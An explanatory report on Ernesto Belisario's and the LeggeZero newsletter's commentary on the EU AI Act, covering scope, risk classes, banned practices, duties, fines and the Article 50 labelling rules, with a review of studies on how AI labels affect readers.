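# Ernesto Belisario's commentary on the EU AI Act

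## Who Belisario is and where he comments on the AI Act

Ernesto Belisario is an Italian lawyer who works on technology law and public administration law. He is a senior partner at the firm E-Lex and co-writes LeggeZero ("Law Zero"), a free weekly newsletter in Italian on AI and law. Since December 2023, he and his colleagues have used the newsletter to explain and judge the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. He has also spoken about AI and its rules in training sessions, on a podcast and at public debates.

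### Professional background

Belisario came to AI through the digitalisation of public offices. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, which runs to about 2019, he specialised in administrative law at the University of Naples Federico II, ran his own practice from 2000 to 2013 and became a partner at E-Lex in October 2013. Most of the work it lists concerns electronic documents, administrative transparency, privacy and open data (public data that anyone may reuse). He coordinated the group that wrote the Italian Open Data Licence, and from May 2017 to June 2018 he advised the minister for simplification and public administration. His clients included Italy's national digital agency and the regions of Lombardy, Tuscany and Piedmont. *Ernesto Belisario*, a profile on the website of the Open Government Partnership, an international initiative, lists him as a member of its Italian team.

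His other main field is data protection. He acts as data protection officer, the person who oversees an organisation's compliance with EU privacy law, for companies and public bodies. In 2018 he edited a commentary on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with Giovanni Maria Riccio and Guido Scorza, whose surnames once appeared with his in the firm's name. E-Lex's *Lo studio* describes the firm as a technology law "boutique" whose intended clients include multinationals, startups and public administrations. According to *Ernesto Belisario*, his speaker's page for the Privacy Symposium conference, he teaches privacy and digital transformation law at several universities, and he spoke at the conference in 2023, 2024 and 2025 on data protection in Italy.

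Belisario writes about the AI Act as an adviser to the kinds of organisation that must comply with it. He sees the practical burdens up close, but he also has a professional interest in clients taking the law seriously, which may influence his and his colleagues' advice to prepare early.

### What the AI Act regulates and whom it binds

The AI Act sets rules for developing, selling and using AI systems, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano le regole. Ora si capirà chi le applica* notes that this wording follows an OECD definition. *AI Act: cosa succede adesso?* (2023), the third issue of the LeggeZero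 newsletter, reported the OECD text when it was new and correctly expected lawmakers to use it as their reference. Article 2 of Italy's own AI law, Law 132/2025 (*Legge 23 settembre 2025*, 2025), adopts the EU definition by cross-reference.

Belisario set out the Act's purpose and scope under his own name in *AI Act e proprietà intelletuale nel mondo della comunicazione*, a set of slides apparently from September 2024 for CNA, an Italian association of craft and small businesses. The slides quote recital 1, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which gives the law two aims: a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and a single market in which AI products and services move freely. Member states may not add restrictions unless the Act expressly allows it. Belisario himself describes the Act mainly as a set of rules protecting people's rights. This description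 is accurate but incomplete, because the market aim explains much of the law's structure, including the duties on importers and distributors and the limited room for national laws such as Italy's.

The Act reaches well beyond companies based in the EU. It binds:

- providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established;
- deployers established or located in the EU;
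- providers and deployers in other countries, where people use the system's output in the EU;
- importers, distributors, the EU representatives of foreign providers, and manufacturers that sell an AI system with their product under their own brand.

Article 2 also covers affected persons in the EU, who gain rights under the Act but not the duties of a provider or deployer.

Belisario's slide on Article 2 gives nearly the same list, but partly in the wording of the European Commission's 2021 proposal. It has "users" where the final text has "deployers", and it leaves out general-purpose models, which the proposal did not cover. The word "users" could make a small business owner think, wrongly, that the Act imposes duties on anyone who opens a chatbot at home.

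*AI Act: istruzioni per l'uso* (2024), the LeggeZero newsletter's guide to the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024, lists three exclusions: private use, systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and scientific research and development. The guide describes the research exclusion more loosely than the law does. It says that systems "necessary" for research on AI are exempt, while Article 2 exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A hospital that buys an ordinary commercial system and uses it in a study could not rely on the Article 2 exemption. The guide also omits Article 2's partial exclusion for free and open-source systems.

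### Provider, deployer and general-purpose model

Nearly every duty in the Act depends on which role a person or organisation has.

A **provider** develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. *Quanto sei trasparente?* (2026), the LeggeZero newsletter's issue on the Act's transparency rules, shortens this to whoever develops systems and puts them on the market. That definition covers OpenAI but omits a case that matters to Belisario's public-sector readers. A town council that pays a contractor to build a chatbot, then launches it under the council's name, is also a provider.

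A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, as an employer does when it uses AI software to select job applicants. LeggeZero stresses that it makes no difference whether the deployer is public or private. One organisation can hold both roles, as the town council would once its staff began using the chatbot.

A **general-purpose model** can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT, are an example. The March guide gives ChatGPT itself as the example, which blurs the Act's distinction between models and systems. ChatGPT is a system because it has an interface that people use, and the model is a component of it. The Act gives model providers and system providers different duties, and a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can be a provider of the system only.

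### From proposal to publication

The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council (the body in which national ministers sit) and the Commission reached a political agreement in December 2023, after a final session that lasted more than 36 hours, according to LeggeZero. *AI Act dell'Unione Europea* (Seccia, 2024) dates the Parliament's approval to 13 March 2024 and the regulation to 13 June. The Council approved the law on 21 May; *Regolamento europeo sull'IA* (Masciullo, 2024) gives the right date but wrongly names the European Council, a different institution made up of heads of state or government. The regulation was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

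LeggeZero's forecasts were slightly early. In December 2023 the newsletter predicted publication in the spring, and in March 2024 it predicted entry into force in May. The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, as Scorza and Massimi explain in their short summary for schools, *AI Act* (2025). But its duties start on different dates, and the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed some of them in July 2026.

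### The main texts

LeggeZero #3 came out within hours of the political agreement, probably on Saturday 9 December 2023. It is an opinion essay that told the newsletter's general readers what the negotiators had agreed and what would happen next. It opens with the old line, attributed to Bismarck, about not watching how laws and sausages are made. Belisario then warns against haste, because no final text existed yet and a proper legal analysis was impossible. He instead gives a first political judgement and asks Italy to choose its supervisory authority quickly.

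By 13 March 2024 a reliable text was available, and LeggeZero published the guide mentioned earlier as a special edition that day, when the Parliament voted. The guide is for companies, public administrations and citizens, and attaches the Italian text of the Act, which runs to more than 450 pages. It answers ten questions: what the Act is, what its principles are, whom it binds, how it classifies systems, what duties follow, what it requires for generative AI, which rights it grants, who enforces it, what the penalties are and when it applies. The answers are short and mostly cite the relevant article, so readers can check them. Of the four issues, this one is the closest to a reference work, and LeggeZero referred readers back to it four months later.

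LeggeZero's *L'AI Act è stato pubblicato* (2024), issue #33, followed the Act's publication in the Official Journal. The law was now 144 pages long, shorter than before mainly because of layout, with the same 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes. The issue is a reading guide for providers and for the businesses, administrations and professionals that use AI in their work. It collects summaries, a timeline and links to other tools, including lectures by the law professor Giovanni Ziccardi that go through the regulation line by line. The first lecture takes more than two hours and twenty minutes to cover 90 recitals. The issue recommends the series on the grounds that anyone who applies the Act professionally should start from the original text and not from summaries, which is good advice for readers of this guide too.

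Issue #33 also includes a voice message from Belisario on why the AI Act concerns everyone, a question the newsletter's writers say they often hear. The issue prints the question but gives his answer only in the audio.

Two years later, at the start of August 2026, LeggeZero #130 came out as the Act's transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes began to apply. It explains those duties both to people who will see the new labels and to the organisations that must attach them. Unlike the March guide, it also assesses the law against experimental research and considers whether labels do any good.

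LeggeZero's *La mappa mondiale delle leggi sull'IA* (issue #28) presented a world map of AI laws that the team built with the civic hacker known as Piersoft. *I nove approcci alla regolazione dell'IA* (#38) surveyed ways of regulating AI. In 2025, *Pillola rossa o pillola blu?* (#75) discussed whether rules could keep pace with superintelligence, and *Ecco cosa conterrà la legge italiana sull'IA* (#80) covered the Italian bill's progress through parliament.

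### What Belisario signed or said himself

The CNA slides are Belisario's fullest written account of the Act as sole author. Because he made them for people in the communications business, much of the material is about copyright, namely whether developers may train models on protected works and whether anyone owns the output. The part on the AI Act covers scope, risk classes, transparency and the fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of effects on people's rights that some deployers must carry out.

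The rest of his own commentary is spoken. He contributed to the last of the six episodes of *Automatica-Mente*, a podcast by the Italian public broadcaster Rai, curated by the journalist Luca De Biase. That episode covers the rules for AI. In the summer of 2026 he talked with Massimo Fellini on *AIstories*, a video series by the news site StartupItalia, about "shadow AI", which is employees' use of AI tools without telling their employer. Radio Radicale's *Da SEO a GEO. Le nuove regole della visibilità nell'era dell'AI* (2026) records a debate in Rome on 5 November 2026, where he spoke alongside an AI policy officer from the European Commission. The debate was about how organisations stay visible once people get their answers from AI instead of search engines, a subject only loosely related to the AI Act.

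### Who writes LeggeZero

The newsletter is harder to attribute. Reletter's *Legge Zero*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, lists eight authors: Belisario, Stelio Pagnotta, Giovanni Maria Riccio, Francesca Ricciulli, Alessandro Greco, Adriana Peduto, Alessia Greco and Stefano Manca. At least three of them are partners at E-Lex. Most issues are written as "we". LeggeZero #130 explains that the people named at the top of every issue are responsible for its mistakes and arguments. They use AI to find and compare sources, translate, make images, test their reasoning and correct drafts, but they decide what to publish after editorial meetings and long writing sessions. The names therefore show who takes responsibility for an issue, but not who wrote a given paragraph.

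LeggeZero #3 is hard to attribute because its essay is written in the first person but unsigned. The author mentions having watched the conflict between free enterprise and the protection of rights in privacy law for over 20 years. That fits Belisario, who has practised since 2000, but Peduto, who calls herself a lawyer "of the analogue era", could probably say the same. Riccio is an unlikely author because the essay cites him in the third person. The issue also names Belisario in the third person, but in a podcast recommendation further down that a colleague may have written. Belisario is the most likely author, but the evidence doesn't prove it, so this report attributes the essay's opinions to LeggeZero.

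The March 2024 guide is more firmly linked to Belisario. His slides reuse its title, "AI Act: istruzioni per l'uso", and repeat several of its sentences almost word for word, including the description of the Act as a coherent set of rules with a human-centred approach. The slides leave out the guide's description of the Act as the first such law in the world. The overlap shows that he was willing to present those passages as his own account of the law, but it does not establish that he drafted the guide, since colleagues at one firm often share material.

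## How the commentary explains risk classes, bans and duties

The AI Act sets duties according to the risk a use of AI poses. LeggeZero's March 2024 guide defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which matches the definition in Article 3. Software that sorts emergency patients therefore carries much more risk than a film recommender, even if it makes far fewer mistakes, because its mistakes can do serious harm.

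The guide does not mention that most organisations never have to calculate this risk. Lawmakers assessed the risks in advance and wrote the results into lists. These appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act with the changes of July 2026. Article 5 lists the banned practices, Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, and Annex I lists the EU product laws that can make an AI safety component high-risk. An organisation finds its system's risk class by checking what it uses the system for against these lists. The definition of risk matters more when a provider has to manage the dangers of its own system under Article 9.

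### Three classes or four

The March guide has three risk classes: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. LeggeZero #3, published three months earlier, had four because it counted a "specific" risk to transparency as a separate class. The difference is in presentation, since both issues mention duties to tell people that AI is involved, which are now in Article 50. The guide adds these duties after the three classes.

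Official sources usually count four risk classes. The European Commission's explanatory web page, *Legge sull'IA*, places a "transparency risk" between high and minimal risk. AgID, Italy's national digital agency, calls the same class "limited" risk. No article of the Act sets out either scale.

Three classes fit the legal text slightly better, because the transparency duties can apply to a high-risk system too. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also make clear that it is a machine, unless that is obvious. But a reader of the guide could place an ordinary customer-service chatbot in the lowest class, which LeggeZero describes as exempt from regulatory duties. The guide's next paragraph makes the opposite error by applying the transparency duties to "all" AI models, when Article 50 covers only certain systems. Even video games and spam filters, the guide's examples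 of low risk, carry a duty, since the AI literacy rule in Article 4 covers AI systems of every class.

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, and the guide's only example is software for selecting staff. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or the product itself, and the laws in Annex I require an independent body to check that product. It can also count as high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and borders, and justice and democratic processes.

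The guide omits the exemption in Article 6(3). A system in an Annex III field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Tufarelli and La Porta (2026) point out in *Digital Omnibus sull'IA* that the amended Act keeps this registration duty.

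### What Article 5 bans

The March guide gives three examples of banned uses: manipulating behaviour with subliminal techniques, classifying people by biometric traits, and social scoring (rating people by their social behaviour). Issue #3 also names predictive policing. Article 5 originally banned eight practices. The Digital Omnibus on AI added two more, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

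| Banned practice | Main limits | Mentioned by LeggeZero in 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Must materially distort behaviour and make significant harm at least likely | March guide, subliminal techniques only |
| Exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Same harm test | No |
| Social scoring | Must lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | #3 and March guide |
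| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | #3 |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | Covers images from the internet or CCTV | No |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses allowed | No |
| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling of lawfully acquired datasets allowed | March guide, in broader terms |
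| Real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement | Allowed, with authorisation, for certain victims and missing persons, serious threats and suspects in serious crimes | No |
| Making realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person (2026) | Allowed with the person's explicit consent | No |
| Making child sexual abuse material (2026) | Exception for lawful work such as police investigations | No |

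Some of LeggeZero's examples of banned practices are broader than the bans in the Act. Article 5 bans only some predictive policing. Software that estimates someone's risk of reoffending partly from past crimes is high-risk under Annex III, and a map of likely burglary spots falls outside the ban because it does not assess individuals. Using biometric data to sort people by protected attributes that Article 5 does not list is also high-risk, not banned. These simplifications are forgivable in #3, which came out before the final text.

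The guide's omissions matter more. An employer who relied on it would not learn that the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. This is probably the ban most likely to affect an ordinary business.

The 2026 additions respond to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, and to AI-generated child abuse material. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set out the scope of the new bans. A provider may not market a system designed to make such material. It also may not market a general image generator that foreseeably produces the material without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters on prompts and outputs. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so an advertising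 agency whose tool produces a nude by accident has not broken it. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons or edits that expose no more of the person, such as a new background.

Someone who makes these images at home for private reasons is not a deployer, so the Act's ban on use does not apply to them, though criminal law may.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The guide lists six main duties for providers, most of them from Article 16. Providers must meet the Act's technical requirements, put their name and address on the system, run a quality management system, draw up an EU declaration of conformity, correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and give the authorities the information they ask for. The technical requirements, set out in Articles 9 to 15, include managing risks throughout the system's life, using sufficiently representative data, building in automatic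 logs, writing clear instructions and making human oversight possible.

The list omits the conformity assessment, which gives the declaration its value. Before selling the system, the provider must have it checked against those requirements, and in many cases can do the check itself. AgID explains that independent bodies mainly check certain biometric systems and products whose own sector laws require an independent check. The provider must also affix the CE mark, register most Annex III systems in the EU database and keep the documentation for ten years.

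Two phrases in LeggeZero's guide could mislead a company planning its budget. The guide's example of a quality management system is a document that guarantees compliance with the Act, but Article 17 requires thirteen written elements, including testing procedures, data management, incident reporting and clear internal responsibilities. The Digital Omnibus extended a simplified version of the system from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies. The guide also presents its list of duties as applying to both providers and importers, but under Article 23 an importer mainly checks that the non-EU provider has done its work and does not need its own quality management system.

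Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26. The guide lists using the system properly, assigning oversight to competent people, monitoring the system, reporting malfunctions to the provider and cooperating with the authorities. It presents this list as partial, but several of the omitted duties matter to the employers and public offices that read LeggeZero. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems and may not use one that is missing from the database.

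The guide contradicts itself on the fundamental rights impact assessment. Its description of the high-risk class presents the assessment as a requirement for high-risk systems in general. Its list of deployers' duties, further down, limits the assessment to the cases in Article 27, which is correct. Those cases are:

- public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, when they use an Annex III system outside critical infrastructure;
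- any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance.

A private manufacturer that acted on the broad sentence would waste money on a study the law does not require, but it would not break any rule. The sentence is riskier for a public body because it does not state who must do the assessment. A council that left the job to its software supplier would be in breach. The council may draw on an assessment the provider has already done, but it remains responsible for fulfilling the duty.

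### General-purpose models and the open-source error

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 53, whatever the risk class of the products built on their models. The guide lists three: keeping technical documentation, adopting a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and publishing a summary of the training content. It leaves out a fourth, the duty to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. LeggeZero also connects the public summary with the right to opt out of training. Article 53 puts the opt-out under the copyright policy, which must identify and respect it.

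The guide's most harmful error concerns open-source models. LeggeZero says their providers are exempt from "these obligations" unless the model presents a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. (The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.) But Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers only from the technical documentation and the information for other companies, so they are exempt from only one of the three duties in the guide. They still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. The exemption applies only if the licence lets others use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use.

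A start-up that released an open model and followed the guide would therefore break the law twice. Under Article 101, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That article does not set a lower maximum fine for small companies.

### The scale of fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for most other breaches. The guide lists three levels: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1.5% for incorrect information. The last percentage should be 1%, as in Osborne Clarke's text of Article 99.

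The mistake has little practical effect. For a large company the ceiling is the higher of the two amounts, so the wrong percentage makes no difference unless turnover exceeds €500 million. At €1 billion, the guide's ceiling would be €15 million instead of the correct €10 million, which seems unlikely to change how a company behaves.

The guide's omissions matter more to small and medium-sized companies, whose maximum fine under Article 99 is the lower of the two amounts. A firm with a turnover of €2 million that used a banned system would risk at most €140,000, but an owner relying on the guide would think the maximum was €35 million. Since July 2026, slightly larger companies known as small mid-caps have had the same protection, except for banned practices.

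The guide's category of "other" breaches is also too broad. The 3% level applies to a list of provisions that includes Articles 16 and 26 but not Article 27. A deployer that skips the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 therefore faces whatever penalty its own country has set. Each country also decides how far authorities may fine public bodies.

### An illustration: software that ranks job applicants

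This illustrative example does not come from Belisario or LeggeZero. A town council receives 600 applications for ten office jobs. It buys software that scores each CV for likely job performance, and its staff interview the top 50 applicants.

The software is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply, since predicting someone's performance at work is a form of profiling. The rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027.

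The company that makes the software is the provider. It must check its data for bias, such as a pattern that would lead to lower scores for people with career breaks, and take steps to correct it. It must also document the system, write instructions for the council, carry out the conformity assessment, affix the CE mark and register the system. If the council put its own name on the software, it would take over these duties.

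As the deployer, the council must check that the software is in the EU database and register its own use. It has to tell all 600 applicants that it is using the system, keep the logs, and put someone in charge who has the training and authority to overrule the ranking. Before the first use, it must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment that covers:

- where in the selection process it will use the software;
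- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of applicants the software may affect;
- what harm they could suffer;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the council will do if something goes wrong, and how applicants can complain.

The council then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces these rules. Since July 2026 the council has been able to refer to, or reuse, parts of any data protection impact assessment it has done under the GDPR.

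Italian administrative law adds further limits. Francario (2024), in *AI Act e pubblica amministrazione*, describes two judgments from 2019 and 2020 by the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. The judgments require public bodies to let people find out how an algorithm reached its result, and bar them from leaving a decision entirely to the algorithm.

An applicant ranked 400th who gets no interview can ask the council for a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The guide describes this right but leaves out the conditions in Article 86. The system must be listed in Annex III, again outside critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Rejection for a public job would very probably qualify.

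The applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority, but the Act does not let them inspect the training data. The guide could give the opposite impression, because it lists publishing documentation, including training data, among the Act's traceability measures. Providers of high-risk systems keep the technical documentation available to the authorities, not to the public.

If a private furniture maker used the same software to rank the same number of applicants, the software would still be high-risk and its developer would have the same duties. The firm would still have to oversee the system, keep logs and inform applicants, who would have the same rights to an explanation and to complain. But it would not have to register its use or carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, though the GDPR might still require a data protection impact assessment. The applicants would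 face the same probability and severity of harm, but Article 27 treats the two employers differently because one is a public body.

A private company that runs a public service, such as the town's school buses, would still have to do the assessment. An ordinary private bank would need one for its credit-scoring software but not for its recruitment software.

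## Telling people that AI was used: the rules and the doubts about labels

Many people will see the notices and labels that Article 50 of the AI Act has required since 2 August 2026. LeggeZero #130 explains that when people could mistake a machine for a person, or artificial content for authentic content, Article 50 is meant to ensure they have a way of knowing.

### What providers must build in

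The provider of a chatbot or voice assistant must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The guidelines also apply the duty to AI agents, which the newsletter does not discuss. An agent that contacts a restaurant to book a table should disclose that it is a machine and whom it is acting for.

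The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) still expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also add a machine-readable mark to the output, so that software can detect that AI made it. The mark may be metadata attached to the file or a watermark hidden in an image's pixels. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. LeggeZero dates this duty to 2 December 2026, but that date applies only to systems on the market before 2 August that year.

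### What deployers must disclose

Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or to biometric categorisation, which sorts people by their physical or behavioural traits. For instance, a games company could show players a message before the game begins, explaining that the camera records their faces to read their emotions. Such a notice does not make a banned use lawful, so the ban on inferring emotions at work still applies to an employer who gives one.

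Deployers must also label deepfakes. Article 3 defines these as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, and does not require any intention to deceive. A synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating the staff counts as a deepfake, but one of mice arguing about cheese does not.

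LeggeZero opens with fake photographs of the singer Katy Perry at the 2024 Met Gala, which fooled even her mother. The incident shows why labels are appealing, but Article 50 might not require one for such pictures. A fan who made similar pictures for fun and posted them on social media today would not have to label them, because the deployer's duties do not cover purely personal use. Only the provider of the image generator would have a duty, which is to mark the file.

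Text needs a label only if a deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or public services. The deployer may leave the label out if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. LeggeZero states this exception correctly but briefly, and a press office might conclude that a quick read-through is enough. Under the guidelines, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and check the facts. Correcting the spelling does not count, and the exception lapses if AI makes substantive changes after approval. The public must also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them. A council could therefore publish an AI-written storm warning without a label if a competent official had checked it.

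Human review does not remove the duty to label a deepfake. If a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This lighter rule covers a film with a digitally rejuvenated actor, but not a teleshopping-style video in which synthetic customers demonstrate a product.

All these disclosures must be clear, distinguishable and made no later than the first interaction or exposure, and breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts, gives practical details on marking and labelling, and organisations can sign it voluntarily. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports about 190 signatories by the end of July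 2026. LeggeZero lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers that signed, and Fastweb and Bulgari among the deployers. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other organisations must show that their own methods meet the law.

### The Vogue advertisement

The August 2025 issue of Vogue carried a two-page advertisement for the clothing brand Guess, featuring a model with flawless skin. Seraphinne Vallora, an agency specialising in AI-generated models, made the pictures. A small line at the edge read "Produced by Seraphinne Vallora on AI". According to LeggeZero, most readers noticed this line only after a TikTok video pointed it out, and such a line would not meet the European rules.

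For an advertisement made today, that is very probably right. The 2025 pictures need no label, because the duty does not apply to deepfakes made before 2 August 2026. A realistic synthetic model fits the Commission's broad reading of a deepfake, although a court might read "existing persons" more narrowly. Guess could try to present such pictures as creative work, but the guidelines exclude purely commercial content from the lighter rule. Even creative works need a clear and distinguishable disclosure, which means one that people cannot easily miss under normal conditions.

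The newsletter does not discuss who would be liable. The agency would be, but Vogue probably would not, since a business that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer. Guess's liability would depend on its part in the decision to use AI. A company that commissions an advertisement, with no control over whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. But a client that chose an agency known for AI-generated models would struggle to argue that it had no say.

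A bigger label would have solved the legal problem, but shoppers still could not have told from the word "AI" which parts of the picture were real or whether the dress would look like that on anyone. After the criticism, the agency explained that it had started from a photo shoot in which a real model wore Guess's clothes in a studio for a week.

### What the four studies found

LeggeZero's main doubt is that a label describes how someone made the content, when readers usually want to know whether they can believe it. The newsletter also cites the broader idea of transparency that the Commission's expert group had in 2019, which included traceable data, explanations suited to different audiences and honest information about a system's limits. It then discusses four studies of how labels affect the people who see them.

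Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Every label the researchers tested reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, the plain "AI-generated" label reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. That label did not significantly change, in either experiment, people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on the post.

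LeggeZero reports these results accurately but omits one that would have supported its later call for better labels. In the first experiment, labels that described the image as artificial, manipulated or false reduced people's willingness to share and like it. The effects were smaller in the second experiment, and many disappeared under a stricter statistical test. Still, wording seems to matter, and Article 50 does not prescribe an exact phrase for deepfakes.

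For text, the newsletter relies on *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025). They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no author named. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference to persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share.

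LeggeZero concludes that readers knew who had written the text and were still influenced in the same way. That is slightly too strong, since the data are compatible with a difference of about two points in either direction between the AI label and no label. It is also unclear whether the result counts against labels. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument should not become less convincing because a machine wrote it. The newsletter itself insists that "made with AI" does not mean "false".

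Its most worrying evidence comes from *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the EU. Participants judged 24 posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image correctly labelled, and a third group saw some images labelled incorrectly.

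Labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for, false claims with AI images. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim.

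This supports the newsletter's main point, but LeggeZero overstates how certain the cause is. It presents "implied authenticity", the assumption that anything without a warning must be genuine, as the explanation. Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer a similar idea as only one possibility. Another, they suggest, is that labels draw attention to AI and away from older tricks such as real photographs taken out of context. They also note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover in their study of news headlines, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*.

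The newsletter extends the finding to all images without a label, which would include AI fakes that escaped labelling, but the evidence for those fakes is weaker. Participants believed them more often in the group with labelling errors than in the group that saw every fake labelled. This shows that a missing label removes a warning, but not that it makes a fake more believable than it would be if no images were labelled.

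In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) consistently found that people had less trust in those who admitted using AI. Their thirteen experiments included more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a legal duty like Article 50 would probably not prevent the loss of trust.

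LeggeZero attributes the loss of trust mainly to a perceived lack of professionalism. Schilke and Reimann use the broader idea of legitimacy, meaning whether people see the conduct as proper. The newsletter also warns that labels may disadvantage people who obey the rules relative to those who evade them. The experiments support this only if the evaders go undetected. According to the researchers' account, published by the University of Arizona, people who stay silent and are later exposed lose even more trust than those who disclose. The newsletter omits this finding, which a company lawyer would need when deciding whether to recommend disclosure.

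### Cookie banners and better labels

LeggeZero describes a real and "not small" risk that people will soon ignore AI labels the way they close cookie banners without looking, especially if the label is a generic phrase repeated thousands of times at the bottom of a page. None of the four studies tested this, because none followed people over months of exposure. The comparison is still plausible. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings became less effective with repetition, and some of their own participants overlooked the label at first even though they had only one post to look at.

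A generic label looks even less useful given how much web content includes AI-generated text. The newsletter cites an analysis of 900,000 new web pages by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found that 74.2% contained some AI-generated text but only 2.5% were entirely AI-generated. A "contains AI" notice on about three out of four pages would hardly help readers decide which ones to trust.

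LeggeZero expresses the hope that hidden marks will do more than visible labels, by letting people trace where content came from, check for manipulation and identify who is responsible. Article 50, however, requires the marks to show only that content is artificial, not who made it. The marks are also easily lost. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot removes an image's metadata. The code of practice therefore requires several layers of marking. The Commission encourages social networks that merely carry an image to preserve these marks, but Article 50 does not require it.

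The newsletter also argues for more specific labels that would distinguish a cloned voice from a recording with the background noise removed, and unchecked AI text from a draft that a professional has rewritten and verified. It overlooks that the law already makes much of this distinction, since routine noise removal does not create a deepfake and properly reviewed text needs no label. More detail would help most in mixed cases such as the Guess pictures, where a label could explain that the agency had altered photographs of a real model.

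*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, but the study describes a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news.

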